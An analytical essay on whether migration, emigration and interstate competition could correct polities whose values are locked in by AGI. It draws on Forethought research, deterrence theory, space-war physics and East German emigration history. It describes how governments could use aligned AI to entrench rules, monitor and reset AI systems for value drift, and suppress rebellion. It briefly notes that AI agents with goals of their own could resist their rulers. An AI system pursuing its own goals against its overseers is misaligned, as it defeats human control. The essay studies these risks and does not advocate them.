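# Can exit, migration and competition correct a world of locked-in polities?

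## What is a locked-in polity, and what would correct it?

A polity is a self-governing political unit, such as a state, a colony or a future space settlement. It is locked in if its governing values or rules are very likely to persist because artificial intelligence (AI) systems enforce them. No locked-in polity exists today. The idea comes from a small literature on what governments might do with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

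Much of that literature is about one world government, or one dominant power, locking in its values for everybody. But many governments might each lock in their own rules. The world would then stay diverse while each society stopped changing. Any correction of mistakes would have to come largely from people moving between polities, governments copying more successful neighbors, and rivalry over people, territory and wealth.

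### What lock-in means

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is a report from Forethought, a research organization that studies the arrival of advanced AI. It defines a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a given time if the feature was notably uncertain before then and a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability afterwards. The probability is roughly what an observer would forecast after watching millions of civilizations like ours, without being able to predict the weather or the DNA of future people.

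Under this definition, a lock-in event need not freeze anything. Human extinction counts, and so does the departure of many independent groups into space in different directions, if global coordination then becomes permanently infeasible. The definition also depends on what is likely to happen, not on what anyone is able to do. A ruler who could repeal a law tomorrow but almost certainly never will has locked it in. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), had used the term for features of civilization that are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid that wording because it is hard to say what options a being has if its makers designed it to dislike certain changes. They admit that their definition has the drawback of covering rash and carefully considered decisions alike.

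They also define "global value lock-in" as a state in which all powerful actors hold values from a much-reduced subset of the original possibilities, and none is likely to adopt values from outside it. A world of many locked-in polities can meet this condition even if it contains a hundred different creeds.

### How AI could hold a polity in place

Holden Karnofsky writes in *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021) that many emperors and dictators would probably have liked to keep things as they were forever, but couldn't. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI would provide the means to do so.

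A government would first need a record of its values detailed enough to settle cases that nobody foresaw. Written texts do this badly. Readers of the Bible, for example, cannot find out what its writers would have thought about a dilemma that a new technology creates. An AGI could learn a set of values closely, discuss hard cases with the founders, and answer questions about those values later. Because its memory would be digital, the government could keep many copies and overrule any copy that disagreed with the majority. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of corruption, the chance that most copies are corrupted is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and about 1 in 100,000 with five. An earthquake would hit every copy in the same building, so the copies would have to be kept far apart. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then reach them all.

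The government would also need agents to act on the record. Today officials, soldiers and police carry out a ruler's wishes, but they also have their own. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that even a dictator relies on a coalition of supporters who can abandon him, and that a loyal automated army and bureaucracy would end this reliance. All of this requires a solution to the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and nobody has solved it. Finnveden and colleagues expect that people could, given time, partly because lock-in requires only AI of about human level whose values are close enough to the founders' own. They add that an institution with no serious rivals could ban unaligned AI and so rely on slow, heavily inspected systems. That option is much less useful to a polity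 with competitors, since its neighbors may be running faster systems.

Then there is drift. An AGI that governs has to keep learning, and learning might shift its values. The proposed safeguards amount to never trusting a system that has been at work for long:

- restart the original version from storage and let it judge the hard cases
- brief several copies in different ways and compare their verdicts
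- reset ordinary workers to a tested state as often as the job allows
- have less experienced systems supervise more experienced ones, and inspect their internal computations

If some argument keeps unsettling the systems, a cautious government could stop them from encountering it. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy or all technological progress. So the locked-in values could last without being coherent, as long as nobody examines them closely.

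The last requirement is to stop people from overthrowing the arrangement. Here the paper assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance. In a world of many polities, none would have that dominance over the others, but each might well have it over its own residents. AI systems could outnumber people and watch them cheaply. The paper estimates that in 2022, hardware with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour. A dominant institution would have to control access to serious weapons and possibly the spread of certain ideas. It would also have to prevent unauthorized departure into space, because people who got away could build a civilization strong enough to threaten it. A ban on leaving is therefore one of the tools of lock-in, at least while there is unclaimed territory to leave for.

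Finnveden and colleagues consider their arguments about storage and about suppressing disruption solid, and those about alignment and drift somewhat less certain. They are most confident that stability could last millions of years on Earth, since a society could achieve that by stagnating completely. They stress that they are arguing for feasibility, and say little about whether anyone would want to build such a society.

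### The AGI-enforced constitution

MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) turns the argument into steps that a hegemon would take to fix a constitution indefinitely. A hegemon is a single state, company or coalition more powerful than all others combined. The steps are as follows.

1. Align an AGI so that it understands the constitution and has the enforcement of that constitution as its goal.
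2. Give the AGI the power to enforce it. The AGI might run the country outright. Alternatively, all military and police robots could obey the constitution, refer disputes to the AGI, and prevent anyone from building robots that are disloyal.
3. Store copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, in several places.
4. Reload the original AGI to check that the working systems still hold to their original goals as they learn.

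MacAskill compares the fourth step to Americans being able to conjure up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court.

He adds that individual countries could do the same thing within their own borders, which is the point that matters for a world of many polities. The result could last indefinitely if the country later became the hegemon or could stably keep a share of global power. None of the four steps requires a world government, though a hegemon has the added advantage that no outsider can interfere. Two countries could even bind each other this way, through a treaty that the AI systems in both armies verifiably obey.

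### Lock-in escape velocity

A government would not need the finished technology on the first day. MacAskill describes what he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose some leaders can make it very likely that they will stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40. After three rounds they have covered 70 years, and after ten rounds about 10,000, while planning only one round ahead each time.

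A regime with a 10% chance of failing each term has only about a 35% chance of surviving ten terms, and over enough terms it is almost certain to fall. If the chance of failure instead halves each term, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling. Reaching escape velocity therefore requires each term to be safer as well as longer than the one before. That is plausible while the tools of control keep improving, but much less so if rivals' tools improve too.

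Entrenchment can also deepen. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* (2025), MacAskill notes that a group might at first only make sure it stays in power, and later begin to fix particular laws or values. The point of no return could then come well before the means to make lock-in permanent exist, and without anyone having intended it.

### What has changed governments in the past

Finnveden and colleagues give four kinds of reasons why past governments did not last: foreign intervention, the aging and death of leaders, technological or social change, and rebellion. They think the last three could become far less important.

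A rebellion can succeed because essential supporters of the regime, such as the army, join it or stand aside, or it can succeed despite their resistance. Loyal AI systems rule out the first route, and a large enough gap in power between the regime and the population rules out the second.

Technology has changed values by favoring some ways of life over others. Agriculture brought people together in larger groups and favored hierarchy, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. Such changes would end once a civilization had invented every major technology, or sooner if one coalition were so dominant that no invention could upset its position. I doubt they would end sooner in a world of many polities, because a government that halts research at home may still have to deal with what its neighbors discover. In the authors' own example, Japan had almost completely suppressed guns while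 it was isolated, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

The historical evidence is richest on rulers' deaths, and it suggests that immortality would remove less political change than one might think. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime remained intact through the following year in 87% of cases, according to a news release about the research, *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016). In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016) conclude that most changes of leader open some opportunity for a change of regime, but that death in office does not. Regimes also often survive when rulers leave for other reasons. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, found that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War led to a change of regime, and fewer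 than a quarter led to democracy.

Finnveden and colleagues report a contrasting view from the economist Bryan Caplan, that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Both can be true, because Geddes and colleagues define a regime by the rules about who can lead and who influences policy. A ruling party that drops its founder's doctrines but keeps its monopoly on office therefore counts as the same regime. A one-year window also misses slow change. Death has therefore probably mattered more to polities' values than the 87% figure suggests, and an undying ruler would remove that source of change.

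That leaves foreign intervention. Karnofsky's somewhat different list also includes generational turnover, natural events and the limits on what governments can monitor, and he too singles out competition between societies as the factor that technology seems less likely to remove. A government with total control at home can still be attacked from outside. But he says this threat might also end. If whoever develops advanced AI first comes to dominate everyone else, there would no longer be many polities. If the major powers agree to divide up the galaxy, or if settlements in space prove easier to defend than to attack, many polities would survive with little fear of conquest.

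But outsiders can affect a polity without invading it. Finnveden and colleagues count the demoralizing sight of richer and happier societies abroad as a foreign influence. Polities can also attract each other's residents, trade, and outgrow one another. A world of many locked-in polities might still have these peaceful influences if war stopped changing anything.

### Rescue, reform and replacement

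Such influences could "correct" a bad polity at the level of the person, the polity or the world. Rescue means that a person gets out, though the polity may not change. Reform means that the polity's rules or values improve. Replacement means that, across the world, better polities gain people or resources relative to worse ones, which can happen without any of them reforming.

Suppose two settlements, Alder and Birch, have a million residents each. Alder's AI-enforced constitution bans a religion to which 100,000 of its residents secretly belong, while Birch permits it. If Alder opens its border and all 100,000 believers move to Birch, they are rescued, but the ban remains, and any child in Alder who later adopts the faith will also need rescuing. There has been a little replacement in terms of population, since Birch's share has risen from 50% to 55%, but there may have been none in terms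 of resources, because Alder still has all its land and machines can do the work of those who left.

Now suppose the border stays shut, but Alder's rulers drop the ban because they see that tolerance does Birch no harm. Alder has then reformed without anyone leaving, and everyone there benefits, including people who would never have been willing or able to move.

In the final case, the border stays shut and the ban stays in force, but Birch settles new territory until it has ten million residents. The share of people living under the ban falls from half to about 9%, which looks like a great improvement across the whole world, even though nothing has changed for the 100,000 believers in Alder.

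So evidence for one kind of correction is not necessarily evidence for another. A million successful emigrants show that rescue works, and the free world can grow while a locked-in polity never shrinks. Which kind matters most depends partly on one's ethics. Replacement may satisfy someone who cares about the average life across the world, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks that each person has a claim not to live under a cruel law.

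### How much is locked?

Reform is nearly impossible in a polity that has fixed every detail of its life, though its residents can hope for rescue and the rest of the world can hope to see it replaced. But a government could lock in much less than that. Finnveden and colleagues think an AGI could preserve goals such as a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, reverence for a particular religion, or a requirement that future decisions be democratic. A polity that had fixed only the last of these might still change its taxes, schools and moral outlook many times. Finnveden and colleagues also think it could plausibly be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection.

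How open a polity is depends on whether its locked rules cover the means of correction: who may vote, what people may read and say, whether they may leave, and who may amend the constitution. The number of locked rules is a poor guide. A single rule that gives one party the right to make all other rules forever leaves everyone else unable to change any of them, while a long list of protected rights might leave residents free to change most of what they care about.

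Alder's ban on the religion might be an ordinary law, which AI police enforce only as long as the assembly keeps it. The assembly could then learn from Birch and repeal the ban. But if the ban is part of the locked constitution, the police will keep making arrests even if the assembly comes to regret the ban and votes unanimously to repeal it.

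## Could many locked-in polities exist side by side?

Alder and Birch can keep their different constitutions indefinitely only if neither absorbs the other and no third power absorbs both. A world of many locked-in polities would end if one became strong enough to dictate to the rest, or if they all accepted a common government. Whether such a world lasts depends largely on how fast a lead in AI compounds and how hard it is to take territory from a determined defender.

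### From a small lead to a hegemon

In the Forethought essay that sets out the AGI-enforced constitution, MacAskill expects one country, or a coalition of allies, to become far more powerful than all the others, even if power does not fall to a very small group. He argues that AI systems would soon be improving AI systems, so capability would grow faster than exponentially. A country six months behind would then have a shrinking fraction of the leader's capability, whereas under exponential growth that fraction would stay constant.

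In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson analyzes whether the leading country in AI could come to produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone. He says his conclusions are tentative.

Suppose Alder produces 60 units a year and Birch 40, and they neither trade nor copy each other's inventions. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, Alder has 60% of the total forever. Davidson argues that AGI would change this, because an economy could turn its output into more workers (AI systems and robots), who produce more output, which pays for more workers. He models this with a hyperbolic equation:

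Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is output at the start, t is time, and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so bigger economies grow faster. If k is 1/3,000, Alder starts growing at 2% a year and Birch at about 1.3%.

| Year | Alder's output | Birch's output | Alder's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 40 | 300 | 86 | 78% |
| 49 | 3,000 | 115 | 96% |
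| 49.9 | 30,000 | 120 | 99.6% |

The equation gives Alder infinite output in year 50, so it must fail before then. Davidson's argument needs it to hold only until output doubles every couple of years, and he thinks it is plausible that output could double in weeks at the limits of technology. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

Trade weakens the result. Polities that trade freely grow more like one economy, so the relevant size is that of the trading bloc, and a country with less than half of world output cannot outgrow a united rest of the world. The United States has about 25%, though together with its allies it has more than half. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take the American share alone past half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take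 the American share to about 70%. He is presumably multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight, since eight times 25% would exceed 100%.

No country could make advanced chips by itself without a large initial loss. But a leader that cut off trade would keep its share of world output if every country's output fell by two-thirds, and it would soon make up the loss if its output were doubling every year.

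Copying is a harder problem for a would-be hegemon. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades, partly by adopting technology developed elsewhere. Davidson expects other countries to do the same after AGI. Most of the world's workers and machines are outside the United States, so American AI systems would instruct workers in, say, German factories on how to build robots, and those robots would then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid American companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their current export controls on AI chips against authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized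 power in one country might also try to stop the spread.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects much less copying once AI systems replace human staff, because no employees would know the secrets and no human spy could join the company. Even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone, provided that nobody attacked or embargoed it. But rivals could still copy the products they bought. German engineers could take apart the American robots in their factories, however well the company that made them guarded its data center.

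Allies might also hesitate to shut out others for fear of being shut out next. If 51 of 100 equal partners shut out the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later shut out the remaining 25, and so on. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or credible AI-backed commitments could overcome this fear.

A leader's advantage might not last, since other countries could catch up once the leader ran out of things to invent. RAND has introduced the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that becomes lasting, self-reinforcing dominance. Expanding into space could make a lead last in this way. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so whoever captured the rest would have a far larger economy than any on Earth. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of the solar system. If it couldn't, settling space would preserve each country's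 existing share, and there would still be several powers.

He also considers a single company with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of machinery that doubles every month. After nine months it would have $512 trillion, compared with the roughly $400 trillion he estimates for the rest of the world. He had expected a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI. He later came to think faster doubling was more plausible, but he still considers the whole scenario unlikely.

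In the table above, Birch's output triples while its share falls from 40% to 0.4%, and its constitution stays in force throughout. Outgrowing Birch gives Alder the means to dictate to it, but a world with one giant economy could still contain many locked-in polities if the largest polity left the others alone or found them too expensive to conquer.

### A government for the whole world

Polities might also unite without one of them prevailing over the others. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, argue that several prominent theories of international relations predict global institutions that have the authority to settle disputes between states, and that greatly reduce the risk of war and make cooperation easier. They expect such institutions to emerge within a century or two.

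Part of their argument comes from realists, who hold that states put their own survival first because no higher authority protects them. James Burnham wrote in 1947 that nuclear weapons would either destroy civilization or lead to a world empire that alone controlled them. Almost eighty years later, nine states have nuclear weapons and neither has happened. Daniel Deudney, another realist, rejects a world state as the remedy and favors a federal arrangement in which nobody can use the most destructive weapons unless several separate authorities agree.

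Alexander Wendt thinks a world state is inevitable, and guesses it will take about 200 years. He argues that people and groups want to be recognized as equals, sometimes more than they want security. Those denied recognition fight for it, and suppressing them takes a lot of resources. Even the dominant side is dissatisfied, because recognition from people it regards as inferior means little to it. States therefore come to recognize each other, then to cooperate against rogue states, and finally to want an authority that can enforce their right to recognition.

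AGI could weaken this mechanism. If loyal AI systems do the policing, suppressing people who demand recognition may take very little effort, and a government could entrench its contempt for outsiders in its constitution. Two hundred years is also much longer than the few decades in which MacAskill thinks lock-in could become possible. A common government would not necessarily end the diversity of polities, since Jebari and Adler's definition covers everything from a centralized world state to a voluntary union of sovereign states. A looser union, perhaps held together by AI-enforced treaties, could leave Alder and Birch unchanged and even protect them from each other.

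### Does lock-in need a dominant institution?

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), Goldstein and Salib doubt that AGI would produce a dominant power. They note that the lock-in argument of Finnveden and colleagues assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, which no entity in history has had. They see no obvious path to such dominance if AGI arrives in liberal democracies, where elections, separated powers and individual rights are meant to stop anyone from gaining that much control. They also don't see why many independent groups would agree to create such an institution, since contracts, laws and elections already let people make commitments of different strengths and lengths.

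The appeal to history is only moderately strong, because Davidson argues that AGI would end the kind of growth under which countries keep their relative sizes. But even if Goldstein and Salib are right and no one ever dominates the world, governments could still lock in their rules one by one. To do so, a government needs enough power at home that its residents cannot overthrow it, and enough protection from abroad that nobody else does. North Korea has a tiny economy and has never dominated its neighbors, yet one family has ruled it since 1948. Global dominance would protect a government from abroad, but so might nuclear weapons, a strong ally, great distance, or territory not worth conquering.

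Their objection is therefore a reason to doubt that the whole world will be locked in under one power, but it gives little reason to doubt that many polities could each lock themselves in. That outcome may even be more likely if they are right, because without a hegemon no one could stop governments from locking in their own rules. The safeguards they describe also protect only people in liberal democracies, and an autocracy could acquire AGI by copying it.

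Another of their replies does apply within a single polity. They note that AI agents may have goals of their own, which would bring them into conflict with the leaders they serve. A ruler would then have to bargain with these agents, much as rulers now bargain with generals. Whether this happens depends on how well the agents are aligned, and local lock-in requires alignment as much as global lock-in does.

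### What makes conquest expensive

A polity that does not dominate its neighbors must be able to keep them out. Defense-dominance means that holding territory or resources is much cheaper than seizing them. The standard treatment is Robert Jervis's article *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The dilemma is that when one state buys weapons for its own safety, it can make its neighbors less safe, so they buy weapons too. Jervis argued that the problem is mildest when defense is easier than attack and everyone can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. In a 1998 article, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann proposed measuring the balance between offense and defense as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the defender's forces.

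Suppose the ratio is 10, and Birch spends 5% of its output on defense. To conquer Birch, Alder must spend an amount equal to half of Birch's output. That is half of Alder's own output if their economies are the same size, but only 0.5% if Alder's is a hundred times larger. Defense-dominance therefore protects a small polity from somewhat bigger neighbors, but unless the ratio is enormous, a power that has far outgrown all the others can still afford to attack.

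On Earth, defenders' advantage has always been temporary. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill gives the examples of castles and trench warfare, which attackers eventually learned to overcome. He thinks advanced technology might give defenders a far larger advantage that lasts indefinitely, particularly in space.

### Nuclear deterrence and the control of orbit

Jervis observed that nuclear weapons have much the same effect as cheap defense. A state cannot block a large nuclear attack, but it can destroy the attacker in return, so attacking it makes no sense. *Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2025), an analysis from the American foreign policy institute FPRI, calls this mutual vulnerability. Satellites strengthened it early in the Cold War by letting each superpower watch the other's forces and missile launches.

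Deterrence fails if one side can destroy the other's weapons before they are launched. The blogger pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, writes that a state able to do this to all its rivals at once, without suffering unacceptable damage, would have a decisive strategic advantage. AI might help by finding submarines and mobile launchers and by guiding missiles more accurately. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* adds that countries with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures quickly. According to *Colder War*, a first strike looked compelling in the early Cold War because an attacker could hit everywhere at once with devastating weapons, and the victim could neither block the attack nor detect it in time to respond.

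Two researchers interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours are more skeptical. They accept that AI could improve targeting, but they expect physics and countermeasures to limit it severely. They also stress that no one can test a first strike on the actual target, so an attacker could rarely be confident of success. Yet an attacker would need to be very confident. If 300 warheads survive the first strike and missile defenses stop 99% of them, three get through on average. For even a 90% chance of stopping all 300, the defenses must stop each one with a probability of more than 99.96%, assuming independent failures. Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global affairs center, brought experts together for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), and they also disagreed about whether AGI would fundamentally change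 the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands.

Control of space could change that balance. In a podcast episode from Forethought (2026), Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss how SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, would put interceptors in orbit. These could in principle also stop other countries' space launches, so the United States might be able to keep its rivals out of space altogether. They also discuss whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability to do so but not use it.

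Rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites. *AI+ Space*, by the American technology and security think tank SCSP, describes similar Chinese and Russian capabilities, including a nuclear weapon Russia is developing that could disable many satellites. Interceptors in orbit would also do little against warheads that arrive by truck, ship or low-flying cruise missile. The interceptors seem more dangerous when combined with a first strike, because they would then have to stop only the few missiles that survived it.

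From this limited evidence, I think deterrence would probably survive between the largest powers for some time, but most of the relevant facts about submarines and sensors are secret.

Even then, nuclear deterrence would protect only the nine states that have nuclear weapons and the allies they are willing to fight for. Any other state could keep a locked-in constitution only as long as a stronger power allowed it. Unless many more governments acquire nuclear weapons, only a handful of locked-in polities on Earth could be secure without another state's protection.

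### War between galaxies

Distance might protect far more locked-in polities. In *War in space*, Rob Wiblin presents AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between the Milky Way and its neighbor Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. Each side has the energy of a whole galaxy, collected largely by Dyson spheres, which are swarms of solar collectors around stars. Millidge allows any engineering that known physics permits, but no travel faster than light, and finds three kinds of weapon worth considering.

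Lasers give no warning, because nothing can arrive ahead of the light. If a whole galaxy concentrated 10³⁵ watts on the Earth, it would deliver the 10³² joules needed to blow the planet apart in about a millisecond. (Wiblin says a few microseconds, but that doesn't match his own figures.) Aiming is difficult, because attackers in Andromeda would see the Milky Way as it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beam would take another 2.5 million years to get there. They could still hit stars and planets, which move predictably enough. But a habitat that changed its speed by one kilometer per second at the start of those five million years could be anywhere within about 17 light-years of its expected position. A beam wide enough to cover that region would be too weak to do serious damage.

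Relativistic projectiles, solid objects moving at a large fraction of the speed of light, can locate their targets as they approach. One kilogram at 90% of light speed has the energy of about 28 megatons of TNT. But light from the launch arrives first, giving an alert defender up to about 280,000 years to prepare. The defender can deflect the projectile instead of destroying it. A sideways push of one meter per second, given a light-year out, makes it miss by about 35,000 kilometers, nearly three times the width of the Earth. Even the pressure of light could provide this push, using less than a hundred-millionth of the projectile's own energy, not counting light that misses. The defender must also disable the projectile's sensors or thrusters, or it would steer back on course.

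Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* includes a passage in which Millidge calls the need to slow down the fundamental weakness of invasion ships. A ship that brakes with rockets must carry the fuel to do so. Even if its exhaust leaves at a tenth of the speed of light, stopping from 90% of light speed takes about 2.5 million kilograms of ship and fuel for every kilogram that arrives. The exhaust points at the defender and would be visible for thousands of years. A magnetic sail could brake against thin gas without fuel, but it would radiate heat in all directions. Any survivors would then have to build an industry from nothing in a galaxy full of enemies.

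Wiblin concludes that an attacker would almost certainly use more resources than it could gain, and that each galaxy would probably stay with whoever settled it first. These conclusions hold only if the defender has scattered its population among billions of moving habitats, built sensors far out into space, and kept the ability to strike back and to hunt down any self-replicating machines that get through.

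### How well the argument holds up

Some of the physics in Millidge's essay is wrong. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, a critique of the essay, raises nine objections but allows that the core conclusion may survive. Its biggest objection is that the essay is off by ten orders of magnitude on diffraction, the spreading of a beam as it travels. The width of the spot is roughly the wavelength times the distance, divided by the width of the transmitter. With infrared light of one micrometer, a transmitter 1,000 kilometers wide produces a spot 24 million kilometers wide at the distance of Andromeda. To hit a spot 300 kilometers wide, the transmitter must be about 80 million kilometers wide, or half the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Collectors all around a star might manage this if they kept their light in step to within a fraction of a micrometer. This correction helps the defender,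 because it makes the attacker's fastest weapon much harder to build. However, the critique also weakens one of the defenses Millidge suggested, which was to shelter habitats behind a black hole. The hole's gravity focuses passing light and could concentrate the beam there.

sgeos (2026), in *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection*, questions whether a civilization could project destructive force between galaxies at all. If none could, the first settlers would be safer still.

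Other objections concern the attacker's advantages. The most efficient structures may be easy targets, because a Dyson sphere cannot leave its star to dodge an attack. A cautious polity would have to give up some of the star's energy and scatter its computers, which would slow its thinking because signals would take longer to travel between them. It would bear these losses every year, whether or not anybody attacked, and might fall behind less cautious neighbors.

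An attacker might also find a way to start a chain reaction that causes most of the destruction. The attacker might make stars explode, collapse them into black holes, or trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical shift of space to a lower energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody knows whether any of this is feasible. Vacuum decay would be useless for conquest because it would leave nothing to take, but a polity could still blackmail others by threatening it.

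The analysis also assumes two evenly matched sides that weigh a war's likely losses against its gains. A much richer attacker could send more projectiles than the defender can track. Wiblin also makes an exception for attackers who want the other civilization destroyed for its own sake. That exception matters more in a world of locked-in polities, because a government could write that goal into its constitution, and fatigue would never lead its AI systems to stop fighting.

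Galaxies are also much farther apart than the polities of the next few centuries are likely to be. The table shows how old a laser gunner's information about the target would be when the beam hit, and how much warning a defender would have of a projectile travelling at 90% of light speed.

| Distance | Age of the gunner's information | Warning of a projectile |
|---|---|---|
| Earth to Mars (12 light-minutes) | 24 minutes | 80 seconds |
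| Sun to the nearest star (4.2 light-years) | 8.4 years | under 6 months |
| Across the Milky Way (100,000 light-years) | 200,000 years | 11,000 years |
| Milky Way to Andromeda (2.5 million light-years) | 5 million years | 280,000 years |

Within the solar system, distance gives a defender almost no advantage. Nautilus' *What Military Theory Tells Us About Future Space Warfare* still expects war there to do everyone more harm than good, because both sides would be vulnerable. One large hole in a colony's dome could kill thousands of people, and Earth's gravity would speed up any meteor that an enemy launched at it. Peace between planets would therefore rest on mutual vulnerability, as it does between nuclear powers today, and would carry the same risk of a successful first strike.

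### Who keeps what

If star systems are easy to defend, the initial allocation of territory will largely persist. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill considers some ways to allocate it. If settlers keep whatever they find, the groups most powerful when settlement begins will control nearly everything. If governments auction the star systems, the richest groups will. A more principled procedure might also be misguided, and its results would be just as hard to undo.

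The allocation could come soon after AGI. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond. Each craft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industry on arrival.

Goldstein and Salib are less worried about a rule of "seizers keepers". Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Owners sell to people who can make better use of a resource, hoarding encourages others to invent substitutes, and governments can break up a company that becomes too strong. Even two parties that each want as much of the universe as possible could gain by specializing, for instance if one developed better engines and the other better computers.

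These forces seem weaker between locked-in polities. The United States government broke up Standard Oil, but without a hegemon, no government has authority over the polities. A polity's constitution can forbid the sale of territory forever. Oil has substitutes, but there are almost no substitutes for matter and energy in general. Trade in engines and computers could make both sides richer without moving the border.

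The number of independent polities would therefore depend largely on what happens while they are still close together, when distance offers little protection and one country's lead in AI might be greatest. A power that became a hegemon then could settle the stars alone. But if Alder and Birch both survived that period and divided the stars 60 to 40, each might hold its share for millions of years, and Alder's ban on the religion would apply in every system it settled. Birch could not end the ban by conquest, and believers who wanted to settle their own stars would have no unclaimed ones left.

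## When has emigration changed the government left behind?

Even if Birch cannot end Alder's ban by conquest, believers living in Alder might put pressure on their government by moving to Birch. Their departure might instead rid the government of its critics. Social scientists have argued for more than fifty years about which of these happens, mostly in terms that the economist Albert Hirschman introduced in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970).

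### Hirschman's theory

Hirschman wanted to know how a failing organization recovers. Its members or customers can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. When customers leave a firm, it loses money, and its managers learn that something is wrong. They need time to respond, so Hirschman thought a firm did best with a mixture of alert customers, who leave early and give the warning, and inattentive ones, who keep paying while the managers fix the problem.

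But exit can weaken voice, since the first people to leave are often those who care most and would have complained loudest. Hirschman's original example was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad even though trucks competed with them. The government covered the railways' losses, so the managers had little reason to care about lost customers, and the customers most likely to complain had already switched to trucks. He saw something similar in Latin America, where rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile.

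Loyalty, in his sense, is an attachment that keeps people from leaving immediately. This gives voice time to work, and a threat to leave is more persuasive when it comes from someone who would clearly rather stay.

In the simplest version of the theory, the amount of discontent is fixed, so the more of it people express by leaving (exit), the less remains to be expressed through protest (voice). If all 100,000 believers leave Alder, hardly anyone will be left to campaign against the ban. But if Alder needs their labor or their taxes, its rulers may lift the ban to keep them. We need evidence to determine which effect is larger.

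### East Germany

East Germany became a separate communist state in 1949. It closed its border with West Germany in 1952, but people could still take a train to West Berlin, and West Germany treated all East Germans as citizens. About 2.7 million people left between 1949 and August 1961, from a population of roughly 18 million. Many were young, and some were doctors and engineers whose training the state had paid for.

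East Germans sometimes protested even while they could still leave. In June 1953, a strike by Berlin construction workers against higher work quotas grew into an uprising in hundreds of towns, which Soviet tanks put down. More than 300,000 people left that year. Well over 100,000 continued to leave every year, and no second uprising followed. Hirschman's theory predicts this, but fear of another crackdown may also explain it.

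The government eventually responded to these losses by closing the last way out. On August 13, 1961, it sealed the border around West Berlin and began to build the Wall. Discontent that cannot escape does not always turn into voice. The following decades were mostly quiet, because the police punished protest as well as attempted escape.

East Germany did let some people leave, and it favoured its opponents. Michel, Miller and Peters (2023), in *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates*, argue that many autocracies get rid of opponents by letting them emigrate, which leaves a more loyal population without endless repression or bribery. In more than 500 randomly selected East German application files, they found that the state was significantly more likely to release applicants who took part in active opposition. This gave anyone who wanted to leave a reason to join the opposition,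 so the state also punished people for applying, which deterred all but the most determined.

For ordinary people, trying to leave could be a form of protest. Mueller argues in *Escape from the GDR, 1961-1989* that leaving together is often the only collective action open to them under authoritarian regimes.

In May 1989 Hungary, whose communist government was already reforming, began to take down the fence on its border with Austria. East Germans could travel to Hungary on holiday, and on September 11 the Hungarian government let them cross into Austria. Tens of thousands left within weeks. Thousands more crowded into the West German embassy in Prague until East Germany agreed to let trains carry them west. In Leipzig, some of the people who demonstrated on Mondays after prayers in St. Nicholas Church chanted that they wanted to get out, and others soon chanted that they were staying. About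 70,000 people marched there on October 9, and officials decided not to use force. East Germany's leader, Erich Honecker, lost power nine days later, the Berlin Wall opened on November 9, and the communists lost a free election the following March.

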